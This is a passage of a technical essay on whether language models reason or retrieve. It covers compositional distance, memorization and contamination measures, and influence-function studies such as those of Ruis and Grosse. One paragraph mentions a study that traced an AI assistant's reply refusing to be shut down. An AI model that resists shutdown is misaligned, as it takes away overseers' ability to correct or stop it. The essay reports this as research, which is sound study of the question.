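Neither the hull nor Chollet's formula directly captures the new combinations of familiar procedures described earlier. Suppose a model has learned three operations on every number from 10 to 99: reversing its digits, doubling it and adding three. Its training data also contain two combinations, "double, then add three" and "double, then reverse". The test is to reverse 17, double the result and add three, which gives 71, then 142, then 145.

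A simple measure of compositional distance is the smallest number of new joins needed to build the solution from pieces in the training data. Here the pieces are "reverse" and "double, then add three", so the distance is one. If the training data had contained only the three separate operations, the distance would have been two.

Because the order of the steps matters, a wrong answer can show which procedure a model used. A model that fell back on the familiar "double, then reverse" would turn 17 into 34 and then 43, and adding three would give 46. Averaging the results of the separate steps also fails. Reversing 17 gives 71 and doubling it gives 34, but reversing and then doubling gives 142, which is larger than any weighted average of 71 and 34. A convex hull contains only weighted averages, so it can miss the result of a composition, in which the output of one step becomes the input of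 the next.

This describes the task of Kimuya and colleagues better than the hull does. They say that the training data cover resistors, diodes and sensor noise separately but not in this combination. If so, the task has a compositional distance of at least one. The distance may not be much greater, since the voltage formula they derive just adds a resistor's voltage to a diode's, as electronics textbooks do.

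Compositional distance, like the novelty of a procedure, depends on which steps count as basic. It is also hard to check for a large model, because it requires searching trillions of tokens for every place where one method uses the result of another, however it is worded. That is harder than searching for a particular sentence.

### One answer under each definition

Suppose that the model in the last example answers 145. Whether it has gone beyond its training data depends on the definition.

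| Definition | What counts as new | Is this case new? |
|---|---|---|
| Convex hull, with only the starting number as a coordinate | a starting number outside the range in the training data | no, since 17 is between 10 and 99 |
| Convex hull, with the whole request as a point in hundreds of dimensions | almost any request that is not an exact copy | almost certainly, but so is a paraphrase of a training example |
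| Generalization difficulty | whatever the shortest program for the training data lacks | hardly, if that program already carries out named steps in order |
| Compositional distance | a join between steps that the training data never join | yes, by one join |

A claim that a model succeeded or failed "outside its training data" is therefore incomplete without a definition of distance. The convex hull is a poor choice for someone who wants to use novelty as evidence against retrieval, because it can count a paraphrase of a memorized problem as new when the model may well be able to answer it from memory.

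Compositional distance is more useful because it identifies what the model could not have retrieved from the training data. In this example, the model could have retrieved both halves of the solution, since the data include the reversal of 17 to 71 and may also include doubling 71 and adding three to get 145. It would still have had to use the 71 from the first half as the input to the second, and the data contain no example of doubling a reversed number.

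## Measuring memorization and finding near-duplicates in training corpora

A definition of novelty is useful only if somebody can check it against a real model and its training data. Researchers have tried to do this by testing what text a model has stored and by searching the training data for test problems. Both are hard, mostly because the same content can appear in many forms.

### Completing a text from its opening

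The usual test for memorization gives a model the beginning of a passage from its training data and checks whether it writes the rest word for word. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) uses passages of 50 tokens. The model receives the first 25 tokens (the prefix) and repeatedly adds the most probable next token. It has completed the passage if the next 25 tokens match the original exactly.

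Researchers can also calculate how often the model would produce the ending if it sampled tokens according to their probabilities. This is the product of the probabilities of the ending's tokens. If each of the 25 tokens has a probability of 0.99, the ending has a probability of 0.78, but at 0.9 per token this drops to 0.07. So a model has to give every token a probability close to 1 to reproduce a passage reliably.

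Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that models reproduce more of their training data when they are larger, when the data contain more copies of a passage, and when the prompt is longer. All three relationships were log-linear, so each tenfold increase in a given factor adds roughly the same amount of reproduced text. A model is therefore much more likely to retrieve a puzzle from memory if hundreds of websites have copied it than if it appeared on a single page.

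However, a model can complete a passage without having stored it. Morris and colleagues point out that a model told to repeat the word "cat" 1,000 times will produce a long, perfectly predictable text. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) gives the example of "The murder was committed by", which a model might continue with "John Doe" because that is a common placeholder name.

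Tiwari and colleagues therefore compare the probability of an ending after its own prefix with its average probability after many random prefixes from the training data. Suppose, hypothetically, that an ending has a probability of 0.6 after its own prefix. If the average is 0.3, the ratio is only 2, and the ending is just common. If the average is one in a million, the ratio is 600,000, and the model has learned to associate this ending with this prefix. In the largest Llama and OPT models they tested, 55% to 90% of the passages classified as memorized under the usual test failed this stricter one.

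They checked their ratio against a more rigorous measure on only 50 passages and a small model, where the correlation was 0.71. A more basic limitation is that the 55% to 90% doesn't measure how much the models reasoned, because many of the passages that fail the stricter test may be stock phrases. A model that writes "John Doe" after any mention of an unknown culprit has stored a phrase rather than a particular page, and still hasn't worked anything out.

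### Training with and without an item

The more rigorous measure is counterfactual memorization, which Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) defined in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*. For a training item x, it is

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x in S] − E[M(A(S′), x) | x not in S′]

Here S and S′ are random subsets of the training data, A(S) is the model that results from training on S, and M is the model's performance on x, which the study measured as the share of tokens in x that the model predicts correctly. E is the average over many subsets and training runs. If models get 90% of the tokens right when x was in their data and 30% when it was not, mem(x) is 0.6. In effect, this repeats over many training sets the earlier comparison between Model B, which had seen (7 - 4) * 7 once, and Model A, which had not.

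To estimate the averages, the researchers trained 400 models for each of three text collections. Each model was trained on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents, so about 100 models were trained on any given document and about 300 were not. The researchers could then use the same 400 models to score every document.

Unusual texts, such as a press release written entirely in capital letters (0.65), scored highest. A news report about a student's suspension scored 0.28. Two nearly identical articles about stock options, which differed mainly in the company and the figures, scored 0.04. There were so many similar articles that the models could predict one whether or not they had trained on it. Some very messy texts also scored low, because even the models that had trained on them couldn't predict them.

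A low score can therefore mean either that a model does not need the item or that other documents contain the same content. If a hundred websites carry a puzzle with its solution, removing one copy changes almost nothing, so mem(x) is close to zero even if every model recites the solution from memory. To test whether the models can solve the puzzle without having seen it, one would have to find and remove every version of it from the training data.

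The method also takes far too much compute to use on large models. The 400 models had about 112 million weights each and were trained for 60 passes over their data, while developers of large models usually make only one to a few passes over most of theirs.

### How much a model can store

Morris and colleagues measure memorization in bits. If a model assigns a text probability p, one can use the model to encode the text in about −log₂ p bits, so a text that the model predicts well has a short code. They define unintended memorization as the number of bits the trained model saves on a text compared with a reference model that has learned the general patterns but not this dataset. Their example is a training line that gives the 31-digit value of 2¹⁰⁰. If the reference model can do the arithmetic, its code for the answer is already short, so the measure counts little or no memorization when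 the trained model also predicts the answer well.

To measure how much a model can memorize, the researchers trained small models on random strings. Knowing one string does not help to predict another, so a model can predict the strings better than chance only by memorizing them. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 (2¹¹), so each token carried 11 bits and each string carried 704. As the researchers added strings, the total that a model memorized rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with a million weights could store about 5,100 of these strings.

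If the same figure holds for the 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3, the model can store about 25 billion bits, or 3.2 gigabytes. Spread over 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens, that is about 0.004 bits per token. The model can therefore have stored only a small part of its data word for word, which counts against the view that it looks everything up. But a test of 1,000 puzzles takes up a few megabytes at most, so limited capacity alone cannot rule out that a model has stored a particular test. Applying the figure to Olmo 3 is also an extrapolation, because the models trained on random strings had at most 20 million weights.

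The researchers then trained models on real text with all duplicates removed. Models trained on small datasets memorized a lot, but with enough data, models completed passages from their training data no more often than passages they had never seen. Morris and colleagues conclude that every successful completion in the latter case is due to generalization. However, developers' data are never so free of duplicates.

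They also tested membership inference, which tries to tell from a model's predictions whether a text was in its training data. The simple version classifies a text as training data if the model predicts it unusually well. They estimate that this is no better than chance for an average text once a model has trained on 100 or more tokens per weight, and Olmo 3 trained on more than 800. So when a company keeps its training data private, outsiders can't expect to learn this way whether the data included a particular problem.

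### Deleted passages and forgotten test questions

Liu and colleagues tested whether a language model can complete passages that were deleted from its training data. They pretrained models of up to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens and checked whether the models could complete the opening passage of every training document. The 1.6-billion-weight model could complete about 152,000 of these passages. The researchers then deleted exact copies of those 152,000 from the data and trained a new model from scratch, which could still complete up to 40% of them.

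Liu and colleagues looked up a random selection of the passages that the new model completed, and for each one they found a near-duplicate with small differences that had escaped deletion. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeats the experiment with a version of OLMo 2, notes that many of the passages its model could complete were software licenses and other boilerplate, which circulates in many slightly different copies. When Liu and colleagues deleted everything that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, the new model still completed about 1%. Most of these were patterns that anyone could continue, such as counting in Roman numerals.

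Deleting an item from the training data does not guarantee that a model has to work out the answer, because the data may still contain a near-duplicate. An exact completion also does not prove that the text was in the data, since a model can produce some texts by following a simple rule.

The effect of contamination can also fade. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted questions from seven standard tests into the training data of small models, between 4 and 144 times each, and kept other questions out for comparison. A model with 1.6 billion weights, trained on about 20 tokens per weight (a common rule of thumb), correctly answered 52% of the unseen questions, 68% of those it had seen four times and 95% of those it had seen 144 times.

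Longer training reduced the advantage of having seen a question before. In a model with 124 million weights, trained on 15 times the standard amount of data, 12 copies of a question made no measurable difference. When the researchers inserted questions early in training and then continued with five times the standard amount of clean data, the model did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on unseen ones. In the larger OLMo-7B, four copies raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on average, but 87% of this gain disappeared during the first 13% of the remaining training.

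One cause is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so early adjustments fade unless later data reinforce them. Bordt and colleagues estimate that the direct contribution of the first 40% of OLMo-7B's training had decayed to nothing by the end. If this is right, long training should preserve methods that recur in the data better than problems that appeared only once.

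Olmo 3 trained on about 42 times the standard amount, so it may well have forgotten many test questions from early in its training. But the experiments used only exact copies of questions, and two of the results suggest that forgetting is less dependable in practice. Forgetting was incomplete when the researchers kept training on the same 100 million tokens instead of new ones, and questions had the largest effect when their copies were spread evenly through training. Semantic duplicates scattered across a web-sized dataset could have the same effect by repeatedly exposing the model to a problem. The copied logic puzzles in Olmo 3's data were in the reinforcement-learning stage at the very end, so there was hardly any training left in which to forget them.

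### Searching by matching words

Researchers with access to the training data can search it for the test problems directly. Most developers compare n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words or tokens. According to Liu and colleagues, the Llama 3 team looked for shared sequences of eight tokens, and the GPT-4 team for shared strings of 50 characters. This matching is fast enough for trillions of tokens, and it finds copies even when the surrounding text differs.

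An n-gram search looks for shared sequences of n words, so no choice of n makes it reliable at finding paraphrased problems. The sentence "Tom had 7 apples, ate 4, and sold the rest for 7 cents each" has 14 words and so contains seven 8-grams, all of which appear in any page that quotes it in full. The training data might instead include the paraphrase "After 4 of her 7 eggs broke, Ana got 7 cents apiece for those left." Both problems have the same solution, but the longest sequence of words they share is "7 cents". A search for 8-grams would miss the match, while a search for 2-grams would return it along with every page that mentions a price of 7 cents.

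An older approach counts how often parts of a problem appear in the training data, rather than searching for the whole problem. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi et al., 2022) tested GPT-style models on arithmetic problems and counted how often the numbers in those problems appeared in the pretraining data. The models did better with common numbers. On some tasks, their accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of the numbers than for the least common tenth.

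This was good evidence that those models had not learned a general method of multiplication that they applied equally well to all numbers. It was weaker evidence that they retrieved answers, because a model might also use a general method less reliably on numbers it has rarely seen. The models were much less capable than current ones, which can write out their intermediate steps.

### Searching by meaning

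To find paraphrases, Spiesberger and colleagues used embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They embedded 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data, sampled to keep the proportions of its sources, and all the data used to fine-tune Olmo 3 Instruct, a version that answers without a long chain of thought. For each test problem, they found the training texts whose embeddings had the highest cosine similarity to the problem's. The cosine similarity of two lists u and v is u · v / (|u| |v|), which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

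Two texts with high similarity are often just about the same topic, so the researchers had a Gemini model judge whether the closest matches were real duplicates. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises for beginners, the model judged 40% of the matches sampled from the top 0.1% to be duplicates. A comparison with human labels suggested that it missed duplicates more often than it wrongly accepted a match.

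The results differed greatly between the four tests. Spiesberger and colleagues changed several figures between versions of their paper, and the figures here are from the latest.

- For 90% of the MBPP exercises, the single closest match was already a semantic duplicate, and every exercise had at least one among its 100 closest matches.
- For CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems, the shares were 28% and 77.5%. (Other versions of the paper put the second figure at 76% or 78%.)
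- ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic-grid puzzles, is the test mentioned earlier that had leaked into the reinforcement-learning data. Among puzzles with a grid of 4 × 4 or larger, 70% or more had an exact copy there.
- For the murder mysteries in MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, they found no duplicates at all. The highest similarity was about 0.40.

Since the search covered only 1% of the pretraining data, the full data probably contain many more duplicates of the programming problems. But some of the 77.5% reported for CodeForces are probably new problems that need a familiar procedure, rather than test problems that had leaked. In the final check, the Gemini model was instructed to accept a training problem if it gave significant insight into the algorithm needed for a major part of the test problem, which is a much looser standard than having the same content in different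 words.

*Un-Attributability* (2025) applies a similar search to model outputs. It counts an output as novel if the output is less similar to its closest match in the pretraining data than a comparable human text is to its own closest match. The human baseline is sensible because most of what people write also resembles something on the web. But similarity of meaning is a crude measure for mathematics. "(7 - 4) * 7 = 21" and "(8 - 4) * 7 = 28" will probably have very similar embeddings, though neither contains the answer to the other.

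### What training on duplicates does

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested whether training on duplicates affects accuracy. They split three of the tests in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates of one half, with worked solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested the model on both halves and on a related test. To make semantic duplicates of the murder mysteries, they generated new stories from the same logic, in some cases after changing details about the innocent suspect. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

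| Test and training material | Before | Half with duplicates | Held-out half | Related test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3, 27.7 |
| MuSR, new stories with changed details | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 28.3, 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1, 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1, 49.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3, 49.2 |
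| MBPP, alternative Python solutions | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3, 67.0 |

The model improved by about 21 points on MuSR mysteries it had never seen, as much as on those it had practiced. It can't have retrieved the answers to the unseen mysteries, because they were not in the fine-tuning data and the search had found no duplicates in the rest of the training data. It must have learned something about how these mysteries work, or picked up a better way of approaching them from Opus 4.5's solutions. But it did not improve on True Detective, another test made of mystery stories. The researchers call this pattern shallow generalization.

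The other tests fit the pattern less well. Exact copies of MBPP exercises helped mostly with those exercises, which looks like ordinary memorization. Alternative solutions to the exercises helped with both halves and also raised the score on HumanEval, another programming test, by almost 12 points. Because HumanEval is a related test, that gain isn't shallow by the researchers' own definition. On ZebraLogic, paraphrases barely helped, and puzzles reordered, moved to new subjects and paraphrased lowered the score on both halves by more than 8 points. That comparison is hard to interpret because about half of the "held-out" ZebraLogic puzzles were also in Olmo 3's earlier training data.

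True Detective is a weak control too. Olmo 3 scores close to chance on it, so the stories may be too hard for a modest improvement to show. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend using related tests that a model already does well on.

In a further experiment, they tried to use a realistic number of duplicates. If 40% of the top 0.1% of matches are duplicates, then about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate a given MBPP exercise. At that rate, they mixed semantic duplicates of half the MuSR mysteries into 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples, and they fine-tuned a second copy of each model on clean examples only. After ten passes through the data, the Olmo 3 model trained with duplicates scored 16.9 points higher than the clean one on the mysteries that had duplicates and 11.4 points higher on the others. Part of the 11.4-point gap arose because the clean model got worse. For two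 Qwen models, the gaps were 13 to 15 points on the mysteries with duplicates and 10 to 11 points on the others.

I would not call this amount of duplication typical, because it comes from beginners' exercises that many tutorials repeat. The model also saw each mystery's duplicates a total of 40 times over ten passes.

The experiment still shows that training on a moderate number of paraphrased problems can raise a model's score on unseen problems of the same type. The held-out mysteries test reasoning if reasoning requires only a new problem, but they may not if, as Nwadike and colleagues suspect, practice with one type of problem makes the next one routine.

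### From a match to an answer

Finding a problem in the training data does not show that the model used it. Olmo 3 Instruct scored 32.9% on ZebraLogic, although at least 49.5% of the puzzles were in its training data with their solutions. Even if every puzzle it solved was one of these, it failed on at least a third of them. A possible explanation is that reinforcement learning typically uses the solution to check the model's own attempts, so the model may never have been trained to predict it.

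The score also rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, and Spiesberger and colleagues think this was probably because the model trained directly on the puzzles. They attribute the larger rise just before it, from 18% to 28.4%, to better logical reasoning, because they found no copies or paraphrases of the puzzles in the data for that stage. So the final score probably reflects both better reasoning and direct training on the puzzles, and we can't tell from a list of the copied puzzles which of them the model solved from memory.

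Showing that the model has stored the item doesn't settle this either. A model that can complete a puzzle's solution from its first 25 tokens may not recall it when a user words the puzzle differently. Even if it can recall the solution, it may work the puzzle out instead. Bordt and colleagues similarly conclude from their experiments on forgetting that it makes little sense to attribute an answer to the question's presence in the training data if the model answers equally well without it.

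What one needs to know is how the answer would change without the item. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues define a measure for this, which they call counterfactual influence. It uses the same difference as counterfactual memorization, but measures performance on another text y instead of on x itself:

infl(x → y) = E[M(A(S), y) | x in S] − E[M(A(S′), y) | x not in S′]

If x is a paraphrased puzzle in the training data and y is the test puzzle, a large value means that models rely on x to solve y. The comparison between contaminated and clean fine-tuning measures the combined effect of 500 duplicates. It shows that the models used them, but not which answers depended on which duplicates. Retraining a large model for every pair of texts is too expensive, so researchers estimate the difference with influence functions.

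## Tracing answers to training documents with influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if one training document had counted for slightly more or less during training. Computing it requires only the finished model and the document, without retraining. Researchers can use it to rank training documents by how much they raised the probability of a particular answer, and read the documents at the top. One would expect those documents to contain the answer if the model retrieved it, or to explain or use the relevant procedure if the model applied one it had learned.

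### Deriving the formula

Let θ stand for all the weights of a model, and L(x, θ) for the penalty on document x. Training looks for the weights that minimize the average penalty over N documents. Suppose we give one of these documents, x, a little extra emphasis ε:

θ(ε) = the θ that minimizes (1/N) Σᵢ L(xᵢ, θ) + ε L(x, θ)

When ε = 0, the weights are the original ones, θ*. When ε = −1/N, the extra term cancels the document's share of the average, which is equivalent to removing the document from the training data.

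The gradient, ∇, lists how steeply a quantity rises or falls as each weight changes. At a minimum, the gradient of the total penalty is zero:

(1/N) Σᵢ ∇L(xᵢ, θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(x, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating this with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives H · dθ/dε + ∇L(x, θ*) = 0. Here H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average penalty, which describes how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. The first-order change in the weights is therefore

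dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ*)

To get from the weights to an output, let f(θ) be the log-probability of an answer. By the chain rule,

influence of x on f = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ*)

The influence is large and positive if changing the weights to make x more probable also makes the answer more probable. Multiplying the influence by −1/N gives an estimate of the effect of removing x.

### A worked example

Suppose a model with a single weight, w, predicts y = wx. It is trained on three lines from a seven times table, 1 → 7, 2 → 14 and 2 → 23, the last of which is a misprint. If the penalty on each line is ½(y − wx)², the best weight is Σxy / Σx² = (7 + 28 + 46) / (1 + 4 + 4) = 9. The model therefore predicts 27 for 3 × 7.

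The gradient of the penalty on the misprint is −x(y − wx) = −2 × (23 − 18) = −10, and H is the average of x², which is 3. So dw/dε = 10/3. The output, 3w, has a gradient of 3, so the misprint's influence on the output is 10. Removing the line means ε = −1/3, so the formula predicts that the answer will fall by about 3.3, to 23.7. If we delete the line and refit the model, w is 35/5 = 7 and the answer is 21. The formula gets the direction right but predicts only five ninths of the change, because deleting a third of the data is too large a change for it to approximate well.

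With more data, the formula is much more accurate for single documents. If the training data contain 100 copies of each line, w is still 9. Deleting one copy of the misprint lowers the answer by 0.0335, and the formula predicts 0.0333. Each copy has almost no influence, but together the 100 copies cause the model's error, and deleting them all lowers the answer by 6.

A document's influence can be zero even when the model learned from it. If the third line correctly reads 2 → 14, then w = 7 and the model fits every line exactly, so every gradient is zero. Deleting any one line changes nothing, because the remaining lines still give w = 7. As with counterfactual memorization, a low score therefore doesn't mean the model learned nothing from documents of this kind.

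### Approximating the Hessian

The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights has 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries, which makes it too large to store, let alone invert. Older methods avoid doing either by calculating H⁻¹∇L in up to thousands of steps, each taking about as much compute as a gradient. Before 2023, influence functions had been applied to models with at most 300 million weights. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) extended them to language models with up to 52 billion weights.

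They used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It ignores interactions between layers, so each layer gets its own, smaller Hessian. Within a layer, the gradient for a connection is the product of the incoming signal and the error signal passed back. EK-FAC treats the two as independent, so it needs only one table for the incoming signals and one for the errors. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a table of 10¹² entries with two tables of 10⁶, which a computer can invert separately. A final step corrects the curvature along the main directions of the combined table. Grosse and colleagues found EK-FAC about as accurate as older methods and orders of magnitude faster.

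The derivation of influence functions also assumes that training reached a minimum, but developers stop training language models before that. According to Bau Lab's *Importance of training data points*, Bae and colleagues (2022) concluded that influence functions for neural networks are unsuitable for estimating what retraining without a document would do. Influence functions instead closely match the proximal Bregman response function, which describes how the trained model would respond to more emphasis on one document if it had to stay close to its present weights and predictions. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which applies influence functions to grammar, interprets its scores this way.

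This is a serious limitation for the question of reasoning. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits, which are groups of connections that together carry out an operation. Suppose a model stored individual subtractions early in training and later formed a general circuit for subtracting. Influence functions could show which documents would adjust the circuit now, but they might not show which documents caused it to form.

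Even so, Grosse and colleagues found patterns that simple copying would not explain. They looked for training sequences that influenced an AI assistant's reply refusing to be shut down. In a model with 810 million weights, the top 20 sequences shared short strings of words with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. In a model with 52 billion weights, the top sequence was a science-fiction scene in which the computer Hal is lonely and its crew has to leave, which has a similar theme to the reply but few of the same words. Influence was also usually spread over many sequences. The researchers took this as a sign that models do not typically produce their outputs by memorizing a handful of sequences.

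### Factual and reasoning questions compared

Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC to compare how two models answer factual questions, which they have to answer from memory, with how they solve simple mathematical problems. The models were Cohere's Command R with 7 billion weights (7B) and with 35 billion (35B), both pretrained on the same data. The researchers sampled 5 million documents of 512 tokens each from that data, or about 2.5 billion tokens, spread evenly over the course of pretraining.

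Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest in the world, and 40 reasoning questions. For the 7B model, the reasoning questions were 20 two-step calculations like (7 - 4) * 7 and 20 problems on finding the slope of the line through two points. The 35B model got the same slope problems and 20 linear equations, such as 5x + 21 = 91. The researchers chose problem types that the model solved at least 80% of the time in a larger set. Each model also got 20 control questions that resembled the others but contained their own answers. For example, one gives the slope of a line as −22 and asks what the slope is.

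For each question, the researchers ranked all 5 million documents by their influence on the log-probability of the model's complete answer, including the intermediate steps. They divided the scores by −log p, where p is the probability of that answer, to compare long answers with short ones.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues expected retrieval and a general method to produce different patterns of influence. If the model retrieved an answer, a few documents containing it should strongly influence that question and have little effect on others. If it used a general method, many documents should each contribute a little, and the same documents should help with every question of the same type. In the group's blog post about the study, first author Laura Ruis writes that she started the project expecting to find models relying on stored answers.

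### Shared influence within a task

To find out whether the same documents mattered for different questions, the researchers calculated the Pearson correlation between the scores of all 5 million documents for each pair of questions. The correlation is 1 if the scores rise and fall together exactly and 0 if they have no linear relation. Two slope questions whose solutions differed only in the numbers had a correlation of 0.89. For the 7B model, the average was 0.32 across pairs of slope questions and 0.06 across pairs of factual questions.

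Some of this similarity might arise because the questions look alike. For each task, Ruis and colleagues therefore used the highest correlation with a non-reasoning question as a benchmark and counted how many pairs of questions within the task exceeded it.

| Model and type of question | Pairs above the benchmark |
|---|---|
| 7B, two-step arithmetic | 84 of 190 |
| 7B, slopes | 120 of 190 |
| 35B, slopes | 138 of 190 |
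| 35B, linear equations | 34 of 190 |
| 7B, factual | 5 of 780 |
| 35B, factual | 0 of 780 |

The result is clearest for slopes. The 35B model solved linear equations less reliably, and the researchers concluded that superficial features explained most of the correlation for those problems.

Individual documents also influenced reasoning answers less than factual ones, per unit of information in the answer, and the total influence varied less from one reasoning question to the next. This fits with the model having learned a general method from many sources.

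In the 35B model, however, the top-ranked documents accounted for a larger share of the total positive influence for reasoning questions than for factual ones. The researchers suggest that a model may have to see a fact many times to memorize it, which would spread the influence for factual questions over more documents. They also consider noise a possible explanation. For the slope question with the most concentrated influence, the top document was a page about a 1946 lunar eclipse over Kiribati.

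### Answers and procedures at the top of the rankings

The researchers then looked for the answer to each question in its 500 most influential documents, the top 0.01%. They counted the answer to a reasoning question as found even if the results of its steps were spread across separate documents. Among the questions that the models answered correctly, the researchers found the answers to 55% of the factual questions for the 7B model and 30% for the 35B model. They found the answers to 7.4% of the reasoning questions (two questions) for the 7B model and none for the 35B model.

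For the question about the tallest mountain, the documents ranked 1, 4, 6 and 7 contained the answer. One of the two reasoning questions with an answer in the top 500 was (5 - 3) * 12. The second-ranked document contained "5 - 3" within a longer worked calculation, and the document ranked 68 contained the product of 2 and 12. But the second-ranked document also explained the order of operations and was in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so its influence probably came more from the rules it explained than from this particular subtraction.

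The rankings for slope questions did contain instructions for calculating a slope, in code or in mathematical notation. The researchers found them among the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 questions for the 7B model and for all 20 for the 35B model. They identified 20 such documents in total, including a JavaScript function with the line m = (y2 - y1) / (x2 - x1) and a multiple-choice question about the formula. Since the top 100 are only 0.002% of the sample, these documents are very unlikely to have ranked there by chance.

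Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models reason by drawing on procedures from many documents that contain a similar kind of reasoning, an approach they describe as "unlike retrieval."

### How far the evidence supports "unlike retrieval"

I think the findings about slopes are good evidence that the models learned a procedure. The missing answers are weaker evidence against retrieval than the contrast between 55% and 7.4% suggests.

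Part of that contrast comes from how the researchers counted. A factual question needs one document with the answer, but a two-step calculation needs the results of both steps. If a model retrieved each step, and each had an independent 55% chance of appearing in the top 500 documents, both would appear for 30% of questions (0.55²). A slope takes two subtractions and a division, so all three results would appear for 17% (0.55³).

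An answer also can't rank highly unless it is in the sample. When the researchers searched part of the sample, they found a full answer to only one of the 20 arithmetic questions. For slopes and linear equations, the only answers they found outside the top 500 documents were the results of three individual steps. So the absence of answers from the rankings shows little about whether the models would have relied on them.

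For the one additional arithmetic question with a full answer, the two documents ranked 896,542nd and 4,997,351st out of 5 million. The second was among the documents that most reduced the probability of the model's answer. We would expect these rankings if the model was not retrieving the answer, but this is a single case.

An appendix to the paper counts the documents that contain answers, including answers to single reasoning steps. For the 7B model, 9 of 43 documents with the result of a reasoning step were in the top 0.02%, compared with 35 of 73 documents with a factual answer. For the 35B model, the figures were 4 of 7 and 15 of 17. Both comparisons agree with the main result, but the gap is much smaller. It is also unclear whether the step documents ranked highly because they contain the answer or because they show the method, since a page that contains 5 + 4 = 9 also demonstrates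 addition.

The sample is a further problem. If the full pretraining data had a trillion tokens, for example, the sample would be 0.25% of it. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the opposite conclusion is possible, in which the models rely on documents so rare that the sample missed them. They consider this less likely for several reasons:

- the influential documents they did find are relevant to the questions;
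- answers to many of the steps were in the sample without being influential;
- the correlations within tasks are highly significant, and the results do not hold for the control questions.

They add that a model would hardly need rare documents to learn to subtract and multiply small numbers.

This answers the worry about rare documents well, but common documents cause the opposite problem. "3 * 7 = 21" must appear in a huge number of places. As with the 100 copies of the misprint, each copy could have almost no influence even if the model had recalled the product from memory. Repetition doesn't always hide a stored answer, since the height of Mount Everest is also on many pages and several of those did rank at the top. Still, the times table is repeated about as often as any text, and people usually recall these products from memory too.

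### What the scores measure

The researchers calculated influence on the whole written solution, most of which is not a calculation. One solution by the 35B model states that the slope is the change in y divided by the change in x, repeats the two points, and only then subtracts. A document can score highly because it makes this wording more probable, even if it doesn't help the model work out that 19 − 62 is −43.

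Formatting did affect the correlations. Two slope solutions by the 7B model used the same method and reached the same answer, −22, but had different line breaks, and their correlation was only 0.55. Two control questions, about children on a bus and marbles in a jar, required no reasoning and still had a correlation of 0.38. Ruis and colleagues accept that formatting explains some of the correlation, and report that the correlation was highest when both the procedure and the formatting matched. They also observe that the numbers in a solution hardly seem to affect the correlation.

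They suggest that the numbers may depend on the model's attention layers, which let it use information from earlier in the text. EK-FAC covers only the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, so the study would miss much of what the attention layers learned in training. This gap is important for math problems, because a model has to take the right numbers from the question and put them in the right places in the formula.

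The study also leaves out the fine-tuning data, although fine-tuned versions of the models wrote the solutions. The researchers justify this with earlier findings that fine-tuning mostly strengthens abilities a model already has. That may be true of calculating a slope, but fine-tuning could easily have taught the models how to lay out a solution, and layout affects the correlations.

A better test would measure a document's influence on the steps where the model calculates something. For example, one could subtract its influence on "3 * 7 = 24" from its influence on "3 * 7 = 21". The difference would be close to zero for documents that only make the model more likely to write multiplications, and positive for those that make the right product more likely than the wrong one.

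### Do influence functions find the right documents?

All of this assumes the rankings reflect what the model learned from. Ruis and colleagues checked this by retraining, though only for fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned a 7B model on 8,000 examples from DROP, a reading test that includes some addition and subtraction. When they removed 2,000 examples at random and fine-tuned again, the model got 57% of the test questions right. When they instead removed the 2,000 examples with the highest influence, it got 38%. It got 43% when they removed the examples ranked highest by a simpler method that skips the Hessian, so that method was almost as good at finding important examples.

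However, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested influence functions on several tasks and found that the method performed poorly in most settings. They blame errors in approximating the Hessian and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged. They also make the more basic objection that a change in a model's weights need not correspond to a change in its behavior.

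Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Under the Influence*. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction, or a fact, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They then trained one model on all their data and another on the same data without the sentences that contained that property or fact. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, so the removed sentences had evidently made the difference. Finally, they checked whether influence functions ranked such sentences at the top.

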